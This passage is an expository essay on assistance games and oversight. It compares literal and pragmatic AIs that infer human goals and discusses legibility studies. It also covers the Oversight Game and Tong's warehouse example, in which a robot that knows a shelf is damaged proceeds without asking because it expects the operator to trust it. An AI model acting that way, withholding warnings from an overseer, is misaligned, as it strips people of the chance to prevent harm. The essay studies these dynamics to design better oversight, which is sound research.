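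The result also depends on the AI knowing the true model of the human, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that a person's policy contains strictly less information than her preferences and her way of deciding combined. A reviewer who approves everything might value approvals, or she might dislike them and be very bad at getting what she wants. The AI needs some outside knowledge of how she decides before it can learn anything from her mistakes, and with a wrong model it can do worse than if it had ignored her.

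### The inference ceiling

Exact rationality limits what a literal AI can learn even when the human's actions do depend on her goal. Lazarski and Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, worked out how large the limit is. Suppose an action is solo-best for two goals. For the first goal it is one of k equally good actions, and for the second it is one of m, where m is at least as large as k. The AI starts with a belief b in the first goal. A solo expert picks at random among equally good actions, so after seeing the action the AI's belief becomes

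mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

This is the highest belief the literal AI can reach in one step from that action, however rational it thinks the human is. A human who never errs still sometimes picks that action when she has the second goal. If k and m are equal, the belief doesn't change.

In the earlier block-building example, a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape (both new blocks at the side) and one of two good moves for the second (one at the side, one on top). So k = 1 and m = 2, and the ceiling is

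2b / (1 + b).

| Belief in the first shape before the move | Highest belief after a block at the side |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |

The robot builds whichever shape it thinks more likely, so a human who wants the first shape needs to raise the robot's belief in it above one half. Doing this in one step requires 2b to be greater than 1 − b, which is impossible if b is below one third.

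With m equally good moves for the second goal and one for the first, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/(m + 1), so an overseer with few options has the most trouble with a literal AI. If the second goal allowed nine good moves, a literal AI could recover from any belief above 10 percent, because a solo expert with that goal would seldom choose the one move that also suits the first.

The ceiling matters for safety because a correction is most needed when the AI is confident and wrong. An engineer whose agent is 80 percent sure there is no ban could make the best decision in the current case and still fail to change what the agent does next.

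### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac get past the ceiling by building up models of the two sides in turn. Each level responds to the one before.

- H0 is the solo expert, who thinks only about the task.
- R1 is the literal robot. It assumes that the human is H0, updates its belief and picks a response, with some Boltzmann noise.
- H2 is a human who predicts how R1 will respond to each of her moves, and picks the move with the best expected result for her goal.
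- R3 is the pragmatic robot. It assumes that the human is H2, updates its belief and picks the best response.

Only R3 ever acts. It runs through the first three levels in its own calculations to decide what the human's move means.

In the block example, every correct block earns 1 point and every wrong one loses 1.

| Human's block, robot's block | Payoff if she wants the first shape | Payoff if she wants the second shape |
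|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Take a starting belief of 0.2 in the first shape and a rationality coefficient of 1 for R1. After a block at the side, R1's belief in the first shape is one third. It leans towards putting its own block on top, but does the opposite 34 percent of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of the second shape, because no solo expert who wanted the first would have put a block there. It then puts its own block at the side 88 percent of the time. H2 works out what each move is worth:

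| Human's block | Expected payoff if she wants the first shape | Expected payoff if she wants the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

When she wanted the second shape, H0 was indifferent between the two moves. H2 prefers to put the block at the top in that case, by 0.44 points, because this leaves R1 less uncertain. If H2 always acts on her preferences, she puts the block at the side only when she wants the first shape. R3 therefore treats a block at the side as proof that she wants the first shape, whatever it believed beforehand, so the ceiling no longer applies.

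This argument depends on the noise in R1. A perfectly consistent R1 with a belief of one third would always put its block on top after seeing a block at the side. A human who wanted the second shape would then get 2 points from either move, so she would have no reason to prefer the top, and R3 would learn no more than R1. Raising R1's coefficient from 1 to 10 already reduces her preference to 0.0025 points.

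H2's own consistency has to make up for this. Lazarski and Fisac prove their result for the limit in which she acts on any preference, however slight. Short of that limit, the pragmatic robot does less well when its initial belief is badly wrong. If R1's coefficient is 1 and the initial belief is 0.2, H2 needs a rationality coefficient of about 2.7 before a block at the side pushes R3's belief past one half. If the initial belief is 0.01, her preference for the top is only 0.017 points, so she needs a coefficient of about 270, which would require her to choose more precisely than any real person does.

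A designer can avoid the problem by giving the robot the limiting rule directly, so that a block at the side always means the first shape and a block on top always means the second. The algorithm in the paper does this. The human then doesn't have to be exact about tiny differences, but she does have to know the rule or work it out, and to start on top if she wants the second shape.

### When teaching costs nothing

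With a starting belief of 0.2, a solo expert and the literal robot always build the second shape and earn 1.6 points on average. The teaching human and the pragmatic robot earn 2, the same as if the robot knew the goal from the start. The human loses no points by teaching, because she has only one good move if she wants the first shape and two equally good moves if she wants the second.

Here the action becomes legible because she stops choosing at random between equally good options. She loses nothing by this, whereas the engineer in the library case spends an hour on the rewrite to be understood, and the human in the paperclips case makes a less valuable item. An overseer who always takes the solo-best action may still have equally good options to choose between, and it makes sense to use that freedom before giving up time or value to send a signal.

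The paper's main theorem covers games that are "action-separable". Such a game meets two conditions:

1. No action that is best for H2 under one goal is also best for her under another.
2. Each of H2's best actions for a goal, followed by the robot's best response, earns as much as the pair could earn if the robot knew the goal.

In these games, H2 and R3 in the exact limit form an optimal pair. The first condition ensures that the human's action identifies the goal, so the robot responds as if it had known the goal all along. The second condition ensures that the pair then earns the full-information payoff, which no pair of policies can exceed.

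The number of steps needed to check whether a game qualifies is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. This is far fewer steps than the common-information method needs to search over all prescriptions. If the game doesn't qualify, the algorithm reports this, so a designer would know to look for another solution.

A signal that loses no reward may still not be enough, because the two sides also have to agree on what it means. Suppose the engineer has two quick ways to patch the date error, equally good whether or not there is a ban. She could use one of them only when there is a ban, and the team would earn the full 10 instead of the 9.2 it earns with rewrites. But the literal agent's belief stays the same whichever patch it sees, so H2 has no reason to prefer either, and the four levels of reasoning never establish a convention. In the block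 example, the top is a good move for only one of the shapes, so both sides can work out which convention to use.

Fisac and colleagues make the same point with a red button and a blue button that a human can press to ask for a red or blue object. The obvious rule is to press the button that matches the object's color, but the opposite rule works just as well if both sides follow it. People tend to settle on the obvious rule, which game theorists call a focal point. The two patches have no obvious rule, so the engineer and the agent would need to agree in advance on what each patch means.

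Because the first condition requires a separate action for each goal, an overseer with five possible corrections can distinguish at most five goals. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method on two goals and two moves, excluding every other placement, and their results use a formula in place of a human. They leave to later work the games in which one action has to serve several goals.

Realistic tasks have far more possible goals than actions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10^400 possible houses and about 20,000 possible actions, so no single action could identify the goal, and the AI has to learn from many actions. It also learns from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the human removed one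 block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. People who built with it rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI that had learned to imitate one.

The same work shows that the solo-expert assumption can be a poor description of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to predict human builders' actions with two programs that had learned to build houses alone as efficiently as they could. The better program's average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 6.85, compared with 1.89 for a model that imitated recorded human play. After three minutes, the programs had finished about 80 percent of a house, and the people 25 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their best assistants with a simulated human that combined imitation with some planning.

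## Whether people act legibly and AIs read them correctly

The people in the Minecraft study may not have been teaching, even though they built houses much more slowly than a solo expert would. A pragmatic AI's extra reasoning helps only if the person it watches chooses her actions partly to inform it. If she doesn't, the AI will read messages into choices she didn't mean as messages.

### Legible and predictable actions

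An action can be easy to predict and still hard to interpret. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates these two properties, which robotics researchers had often treated as one. A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In the paper a person watches a robot, while in joint oversight the AI has to read the person, but the definitions apply in both directions.

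Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand of two objects on a table. The predictable path goes straight to it. For the first few centimetres, that path would also be a reasonable way to reach the left-hand object, so an observer learns little. The legible path swings out to the right first.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who expects efficient motion but allows for some waste, so a path with cost C has a probability proportional to e^(−C). If we count only the cheapest way to finish the movement, the observer's belief in a goal G is

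P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−D),

where D is the detour that the motion so far would represent if G were the goal. Say the objects are 40 cm ahead of the hand, 10 cm to either side, and the cost of a path is its length in centimetres.

| Path to the right-hand object | Belief in that object once the hand is 5 cm forward | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67% | 41.2 cm |
| Through a point 5 cm to the right | 94% | 42.4 cm |

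Signalling adds 1.2 cm, or about 3 percent, to the path. The engineer's patch is an extreme case of a predictable action that isn't legible, because anyone who knew the facts would expect it with or without a ban.

Under this model, a robot can keep gaining legibility by exaggerating its motion further, but real observers eventually get confused. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path can depart from the expected one. In the paper's studies with novice users, legibility rose within the limit, but beyond it people became significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

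### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people change their behaviour when someone is learning from them. They recruited 60 people for each experiment through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner who didn't know where the goal was did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some routes revealed the destination earlier than others. Over three trials with each of these goals, the group with partners took a revealing route 1.82 times on average, and the other group 1.05 times. For the third goal, the researchers' model predicted no difference, but people with partners took a swerving path more often. They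 may have been trying to make their final approach look more direct, a signal the model didn't include.

In the second experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them two points when they stepped on it, so there were eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. People in the showing group could also earn points from a learner who would watch them and then cross a different grid. They visited a greater variety of safe colours and went back over squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. A literal AI that used a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from the showing group's moves.

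The two groups in the second experiment earned about the same from their own moves (p = 0.80), since walking in circles on safe tiles didn't reduce their earnings. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether people would still signal if doing so made their own results worse. The showing group also knew from the instructions that someone would learn from them. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues write that this kind of demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. An engineer who is clearing a queue of code changes may not be thinking about conveying anything.

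### What people do with less prompting

Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, varied how much people knew about their partner. Each participant played a worker who had to walk across a grid to one of several workstations. A program played a fetcher, which had to bring the right tool for that station but didn't know which station it was. If a step wasn't on a shortest path to a particular station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05. If no single move suited all the stations that were still likely, it waited. The fetcher was a literal AI, so the worker could save it time by choosing a shortest path that quickly ruled out the other stations.

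The 45 participants were split into three groups of 15, and everyone played 16 layouts. The first group learned only about the worker's task. The second also learned that the fetcher had to infer the station from their moves, and that the 10% of participants who used the fewest steps would get a bonus equal to their basic pay. The third group had the same information and bonus, but the instructions also explicitly told them that their main objective was to help the fetcher work out the station in as few moves as possible.

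The information and the bonus made no detectable difference to how soon people's moves revealed the station (p = 0.92), but the explicit instruction did (p = 0.01). This fits the earlier point that a bonus tied to the team's payoff doesn't solve a coordination problem. It also suggests that an engineer may need to be asked to make herself understood, not just told that the agent learns from her corrections.

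In 14 of the 16 layouts, the worker could take a path that was both the shortest and the most legible. The 45 participants made 630 trips in those layouts.

| | Most legible | Less legible |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 151 | 389 |
| Longer path | 11 | 79 |

People took a shortest path 86 percent of the time but a most legible one only 26 percent of the time, although being legible didn't require a longer path. Someone choosing at random among the shortest paths would sometimes pick the most legible one, so the 26 percent may overstate how often people were deliberately teaching. The paper also says that most people acted legibly as soon as they could, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages. The comparison between groups is probably more reliable, though each group had only 15 people.

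In the other two layouts, where being legible could mean a longer walk, people tended to take the shortest path. Suriadinata and colleagues report that people with the explicit instruction took shortest paths less often, even where they could have been legible without a detour. Some of them may have walked farther than they needed to in order to be legible.

### When people can see what the AI believes

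An overseer can choose a better correction if she knows the AI's current estimates. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, studied people who shared control of a robot arm. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of an animated arm's motion and chose whether to steer it towards a green square or let it continue. In a second study, 10 people steered a real arm with a gamepad. Everyone saw each layout twice, once with and once without a display of the probability the robot assigned to each object.

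With the display, online participants let the robot continue more often, and laboratory participants gave fewer inputs. Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people intervene more when the robot is wrong and let go when it is right. But the tests they report compare only the total amount of steering, so they don't separately show that people intervene more when the robot is wrong.

They then changed how the robot interprets a push on the joystick. The original rule assumes that pushing takes effort, which a person weighs against getting closer to her goal. The new rule multiplies the effort term by the probability the robot displays for her goal, on the assumption that a person who sees that the robot already favours her goal has little reason to push.

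Suppose the robot gives the spoon a probability of 80 percent and the fork 20 percent, and she pushes the arm one unit straight towards the fork, which brings it no closer to the spoon. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the original rule raises the fork's probability to about 40 percent. The new rule raises it to about 55 percent, making the fork the likelier goal. The new rule gives the push more weight because the robot takes into account that she knew its guess was wrong.

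When the user lets go of the joystick, the robot's belief stays the same under both rules, because the cost is then zero for every goal. But the robot gradually takes more control while she gives no input. This works if she let go because she agrees with the robot, but not if she has looked away.

In a final study, 12 people did three kitchen tasks using the original rule without the display, the original rule with it, and the new rule with it. They gave fewer inputs with the new rule in all three tasks and rated it higher. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how a robot's skill and the legibility of its motion affect the corrections people give, which also influence what the robot can learn.

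### Which mistake is worse

Some people act in ways meant to teach an AI what they want and others don't, so the AI's developer has to choose which to expect. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption does more harm when it is wrong.

Call a human who takes solo-best actions S and a human who teaches T. Let L be the literal AI, the best response to S, and P the pragmatic AI, the best response to T. The teaching human is someone who does at least as well with the literal AI as the solo human does. If U is the expected shared payoff, then in any game with a common payoff

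U(T, P) ≥ U(T, L) ≥ U(S, L) ≥ U(S, P).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. P is a best response to T, so L can't do better with T than P does.
2. T does at least as well with L as S does, by definition.
3. L is a best response to S, so P can't do better with S than L does.

A pragmatic AI paired with a human who isn't teaching therefore never does better than a literal AI paired with one who is teaching. It also never does better than a literal AI paired with the same human.

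The second line assumes the overseer teaches only in ways that help a literal AI, or at least do no harm. In the earlier two-type example, an overseer who sends a signal that the AI ignores lowers the team's payoff from 8 to 7.4, so she doesn't count as T.

The block-building game shows how much a wrong assumption can matter. As before, the human wants the first shape with probability 0.2. The literal robot always builds the second shape, while the pragmatic robot interprets a block at the side as a request for the first.

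| Expected payoff | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human takes solo-best moves | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The value is 1.2 because a solo human who wants the second shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape.

With these numbers, the pragmatic robot gains 0.4 if she teaches and loses 0.4 if she doesn't, so it is the better choice if more than half of people teach. If b is the probability of the first shape and is below one third, the share of people who teach has to be above

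(1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

At b = 0.1 that is 78 percent, and at b = 0.01 it is 98 percent. When the first shape is rare, nearly all the people who start at the side without trying to teach want the second, so a pragmatic robot that takes that move as proof that they want the first shape is usually wrong about them.

### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. An AI saw each person's path and guessed which of the eight reward functions was correct. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic AI paired with people who were only doing the task did significantly worse than the literal AI paired with people who were showing it.

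But the pragmatic AI also did slightly worse than the literal AI with the people trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. This contradicts the first inequality, which holds only if the AI's model of the teacher is correct. The model came from cognitive science, and the researchers used the parameters that best matched these same people.

One reason is that some people in the showing group didn't teach much. The solo model better described 90 percent of the people who were only doing the task, but the teaching model better described only 70 percent of those who had a learner. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent taught, the pragmatic AI's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal AI's hardly changed. The pragmatic AI was still more accurate, so the real people must have differed from the model in other ways too,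 and those differences reduced the literal AI's accuracy less.

Giving the AI a more accurate model of people does not always improve its inferences. A model that mixed solo and teaching behaviour predicted the showing group's moves far better than a model of either behaviour alone, but a pragmatic AI that used it inferred the rewards no better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict actions better and still lead to worse inferences.

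To restate their example for the library case, suppose the records contain nine corrections. The engineer made three under a ban (two rewrites and a comment) and six without one (two comments and four patches). Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 wrongly assigns a probability of two thirds to comments and one third to patches when there is no ban. Model 1 therefore gives the recorded corrections four times the probability that Model 2 does.

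If both models start from even odds on whether there was a ban, then after a comment Model 1 puts the probability of a ban at 50 percent and Model 2 puts it at 33 percent. One of the three comments was made under a ban, so Model 2 is closer. Across all nine corrections, Model 2 assigns a joint probability of 0.148 to the true facts about whether there was a ban, compared with 0.125 for Model 1.

Model 1 predicts better but does worse at inference here because both models start from even odds of a ban, when only a third of the recorded corrections happened under one. If both start from a one-third chance, Model 1 is also better at inference. A developer choosing between models of the overseer should therefore test how often the AI infers the right facts and check the beliefs it starts from.

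### The case for a pragmatic AI

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to human actions "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives the human more control over the outcome. It is also less prone to the overconfidence they associate with literal robots, whose beliefs in this game are subject to the inference ceiling.

The block-building game supports part of this, since only the pragmatic robot always leaves the human a way to get either shape. But she has to know which move produces which shape. If she wants the second shape and starts at the side because either move looks fine to her, she has less control in practice than with the literal robot.

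Their argument is stronger when the robot's initial beliefs are wrong. The proof of the ranking assumes that the literal robot is a best response to the solo human, so its beliefs match how often people want each shape. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a person wanting the first shape, but half of people actually want it. If nobody teaches, the literal robot earns 1.0 on average and the pragmatic robot earns 1.5. When that probability is below one third and nobody teaches, the pragmatic robot is better whenever more than a third of people want the first shape.

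High stakes don't favour the pragmatic robot in the same way. If missing the first shape were more than twice as bad as missing the second, a literal robot with an initial belief of 0.2 would also build the first shape after seeing a block at the side, as long as it knew the stakes.

So the disagreement depends on how many people teach and how often the AI starts out confident and wrong, and neither paper measures both. An experiment could have the same people work with a literal and a pragmatic AI over many rounds, without telling them how either AI interprets their actions. In some rounds, the AI would start with wrong beliefs. The experiment would record how often people get what they want, and how often they pick the informative move when several moves are equally good.

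The choice between a pragmatic and a literal AI depends mostly on how people's behavior changes over time. If people learn within a few rounds to start on top when they want the second shape, the pragmatic AI's later gains will soon outweigh its early mistakes. If they keep choosing at random, as many of the workers in the tool-fetching study may have done, a literal AI with accurate initial beliefs is better. In the meantime, the developer can tell people how the AI will interpret their moves.

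### Learning how people act

A developer can also avoid choosing between the two assumptions by recording what people do. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for AssistanceZero, the method behind the Minecraft assistant, by recording 18 building sessions with five people. In half, the person built alone, and in the other half, an experienced player who couldn't see the plan helped. If people acted differently to guide their helper, a model trained on the recordings could learn that without any theory of teaching.

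Of the eight simulated humans compared, a model that only imitated the recordings was the best at predicting individual moves. But its small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes it had finished 71 percent of a house, compared with 95 percent for real people. Adding some planning raised the model's completion rate to 91 percent but made its predictions slightly worse. The models with planning also seemed to produce the best assistants, which would make this another case in which the best predictor wasn't the most useful model. The worst assistants had trained with simulated solo experts.

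The assistant learns to predict the house and the human's next actions separately, then searches ahead for the moves that should help most. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which has to learn prediction and action together from one noisy reward. Placing wrong blocks lowered the reward, so the assistant trained this way learned to build almost nothing.

With the chosen simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the house and cut the human's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the human helper reduced them by only about four.

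Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They didn't know who or what was helping. They needed significantly fewer block placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed by how the assistant learned when they removed a wrong block.

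This is good evidence that an AI can learn from ordinary corrections by people who haven't been trained to teach. But someone building alone would also remove a wrong block, so the study didn't test whether people would give up anything to be understood, or whether the assistant would detect it if they did.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in a similar way, with another language model playing the user. The assistant would learn to interpret that simulated user, and could misread real users who explain or correct things differently, as a pragmatic AI misreads someone who isn't teaching.

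*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* analyses an AI that learns what human actions mean while it works. The human works out a good pair of policies, one for each of them, and follows hers while the AI learns its own by trial and error. Whenever she changes her policy, the AI has to relearn part of its own, so her algorithm is designed to change policies rarely. An engineer who wants rewrites to signal a ban should likewise keep using them that way, even if the agent ignores the first few.

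Over enough rounds, the two are guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems that most researchers think are different are the same. The 63 percent figure is a worst-case guarantee, and it is weak for small problems. In the library case, after rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1 as the theorem requires, it guarantees only about 5.1 on the original scale, less than the 6 that the engineer and the agent already get when she always patches.

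The AI also has to see the reward after each round. A coding agent that uses a banned library may not find out for weeks that this was a mistake, and until then it can't use its results to learn what her rewrite meant.

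## When the AI asks and the overseer decides whether to look

So far the overseer has mostly acted first, and the AI has had to work out what she knew. The AI may also know things she doesn't. For example, an agent that has read the whole codebase may know that a change will break something, while the engineer sees no reason to look at it closely. The agent can ask her to step in, and she then has to decide whether to look.

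### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025) study this decision in *The Oversight Game* by adding a thin layer of control to an AI whose underlying behaviour stays fixed. At each step, the AI proposes an action and chooses either to play (go ahead) or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
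| AI asks | The proposal goes ahead | The human's correction replaces it, or the system shuts down |

The human can't override an AI that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an AI to ask voluntarily when forcing it to stop is impractical. The human and the AI choose simultaneously because a person can't monitor every step in real time.

The main theorem, which is about an AI that asks less, needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a potential game, meaning that a single function of both policies, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's own value when only that player changes policy. The AI's long-run value is then the potential plus a term that depends only on the human's policy, and the human's value is the potential plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that the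 human's extra term doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. This rules out a human who benefits from simply being asked.

Under these assumptions, if the AI raises its own value by playing instead of asking in some situation, the change can't lower the human's value. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the AI's extra term hasn't either, and the AI's gain must have come from a higher potential. The human's value includes the same potential, and by assumption her extra term hasn't fallen.

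If the payoff is shared, both extra terms are zero and the theorem is obvious. It is more useful when the payoffs almost agree. For example, if the two values never differ by more than δ, any switch to playing that gains the AI more than 2δ also benefits the human.

The theorem assumes the human's policy stays fixed, though, so it gives her little protection if she trusts the AI in every situation. Asking then carries a penalty and changes nothing. Consistent with the theorem, an AI that stops asking raises its own value and hers, even just before a disaster that she could have prevented.

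Overman and Bayati also show that, with a shared payoff, a good arrangement exists whenever safety is achievable. Among the pairs of policies that never take an unsafe action, the pair that loses the least payoff to asking and overseeing is stable, because neither side can reduce that loss alone without risking an unsafe action. Overman and Bayati separately explored whether an AI and a human would find this pair in two experiments.

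### The lava grid and the smart lock

In the first experiment, an AI learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid, and the researchers then put lava in three places along its usual route. The simulated human could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so overseeing replaced the AI's move with a random safe one. The shared payoff dropped by 50 for entering lava and by 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The AI and the simulated human learned separately by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 training iterations, while asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28 percent.

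The players also avoided the lava when they faced different penalties. Only the AI was penalized for asking (0.05), and only the human was penalized for overseeing (0.5). The AI asked at about 40 percent of steps, and the human oversaw at about 32 percent.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use email, payment services and other tools, often with incomplete instructions. Language models with 30 billion parameters played both the AI and the human, and each learned separately from the shared payoff. In 30 scenarios that they hadn't trained on, the average payoff rose from about −20 to 8.4. Over ten training runs, the results at risky and safe steps were:

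| | AI asks | Human model oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

In one scenario, a user wants the AI to give smart-lock access to everyone invited to a party that starts at 8 p.m. Two steps are risky. The AI might misjudge which emails count as invitations (an 80 percent chance of losing 40), and it has to choose when access ends, which the user forgot to mention (a 75 percent chance of losing 40). Finishing the task is worth 30, and asking and overseeing each subtract 3.

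If the AI always plays and the human always trusts, they get 30 − 32 − 30 = −32 on average. Asking and overseeing at every step gives about −18. If they do so only at the two risky steps, they get between 10.5 and 12.6. (The paper gives about 21, which seems to leave out half of the interaction costs and the 30 percent chance that the task halts at the first check.)

The pair that gets −32 is also stable, because an AI that asks a human who never oversees loses 3, and so does a human who oversees an AI that never asks. This kind of learning is mathematically guaranteed only to converge to some stable pair, which could be this one. The language models avoided it partly because they started far from it. Before training, they already asked and oversaw at about 85 percent of risky steps, probably because their prompts told them to do so when a task was ambiguous or an action could cause harm.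 At the first risky step in the smart-lock task, the AI does better by asking if the human oversees more than about a tenth of the time.

Both models' prompts also described the current step in the same words, including the missing end time, so the human model could recognize the risk without the AI's help. Oversight is harder when the overseer can't recognize the risk herself.

### A robot, an operator and a damaged shelf

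Yunjin Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* keeps the same interface and a shared payoff, but only the human knows her own payoffs and only the AI knows whether its proposal is harmful.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp of an item on a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will probably bring down the stack. The floor operator can't read the sensors and knows only how much she values each outcome.

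| Outcome | Value to her | Chance if the shelf is damaged | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Pick is 30 percent faster | 500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster pick, slight misalignment | 200 | 0% | 15% |
| **Average value of the grasp** | | **−840** | **+430** |

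Stopping the grasp is worth 0. Asking lowers the team's payoff by 100 because of the interruption, and overseeing doesn't lower it further. Before the robot inspects the shelf, both sides think there is a 30 percent chance that the shelf is damaged.

Overseeing doesn't show the operator the bracket. It only lets her accept or stop the grasp, using whatever she believes at the time. If she relies on her initial belief, the grasp is worth

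0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49,

which is better than stopping it, so she trusts. The robot knows that the shelf is damaged, but it expects her to trust whether it asks or not. Asking would waste 100, so it plays, and most of the time the stack comes down.

Tong describes the same problem in software. A chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent that proposes to restructure the login system. The agent has found a hidden bug that the change would expose, but the executive sees only the kind of proposal that usually turns out well.

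### The two thresholds

The operator's threshold is the chance of damage at which the grasp stops looking worthwhile. If q is that chance, she is indifferent when

430(1 − q) − 840q = 0, so q = 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

At 30 percent she is just below it.

The robot's threshold depends on what it believes about her. She might be a cautious operator with the payoffs in the table, or a hurried one who would want the grasp to go ahead even from a damaged shelf. Let b be the probability that she is cautious, which is 0.5 in the example. Suppose the two sides agree that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. A cautious operator then stops the grasp and saves 840, a hurried one lets it continue, and the request costs 100 in either case. With a damaged shelf, asking is worthwhile if

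840b > 100, so b has to be above 100/840, or about 0.12.

The chance of damage doesn't appear in this condition, because the robot asks only when it already knows about the damage.

Harm is avoidable if b is above 0.12 and q is no higher than 0.34. In that region, the robot knows about the danger and has good reason to think that the operator would want to stop the grasp. But she trusts, so it doesn't ask. The example is well inside the region on the first measure and barely inside on the second. Compared with a robot that always plays, the agreement would gain the team an average of

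0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

This is an average over two very different operators. A cautious operator's payoff rises from 49 to 271, while a hurried one loses 30 on average because of interruptions she doesn't need.

If overseeing cost 50, the robot's threshold would rise from 0.12 to 0.13 and the operator's from 0.34 to 0.38. A costlier review therefore widens the region of avoidable harm, mostly because it makes trust more attractive to the operator.

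Because of the operator's threshold, a moderately reliable AI can also leave an overseer worse off than a less reliable one, if its reliability leads her to ignore its warnings. Suppose shelves were damaged 35 percent of the time instead of 30. A cautious operator would want to stop the grasp on her initial belief alone, so the robot could count on her to stop it and would ask whenever the shelf was damaged. Her average payoff would be 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = 244.5, about five times the 49 she gets at 30 percent. The chance of damage would have to fall below about 15 percent before she did as well by trusting the robot without requests.

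### Judging a request as if it had been made

The operator's choice has no effect when the robot plays, so she should judge the grasp only by the cases where the robot asks. Her mistake is to judge it by its average value across all cases. If the robot asks only about damaged shelves, the grasp is worth −840 in each of those cases, and she should stop it. The rational voters in the jury model also reason from the cases where their choice has an effect.

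But this reasoning depends on the robot's policy. If the robot never asks, no such cases arise, and trusting is as good as any other choice. The table shows the average change in payoff compared with the arrangement in which the robot always plays.

| | Cautious operator trusts when asked | Cautious operator stops the grasp when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Robot never asks | 0 | 0 |
| Robot asks only if the shelf is damaged | −30 | +96 |

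It has the same pattern as the library case. The top-left pair is person-by-person optimal, since a robot that starts asking on its own loses 30 and an operator who becomes ready to step in gains nothing. Tong calls the trusting operator myopic, which is right if she would ignore a request. But even an operator who reasoned perfectly about a robot that never asks would have no reason to change. Paying her to be more attentive wouldn't fix this by itself, because she couldn't see the bracket however closely she watched.

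As in the library case, the member who receives the signal, here the operator, can change first without losing anything, because she never has to stop a grasp until the robot starts asking. A company that deploys the robot should therefore tell operators what a request means before it has the robot start making requests. This is harder in the Oversight Game, where overseeing lowers the human's payoff even when the AI plays instead of asking.

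### What makes a request credible

Tong describes the gap between the two arrangements as the loss that results when oversight communication isn't credible. An operator might ignore a request because nobody has told her the rule, because she doubts that the robot follows it, or because the interface doesn't present the request as a warning.

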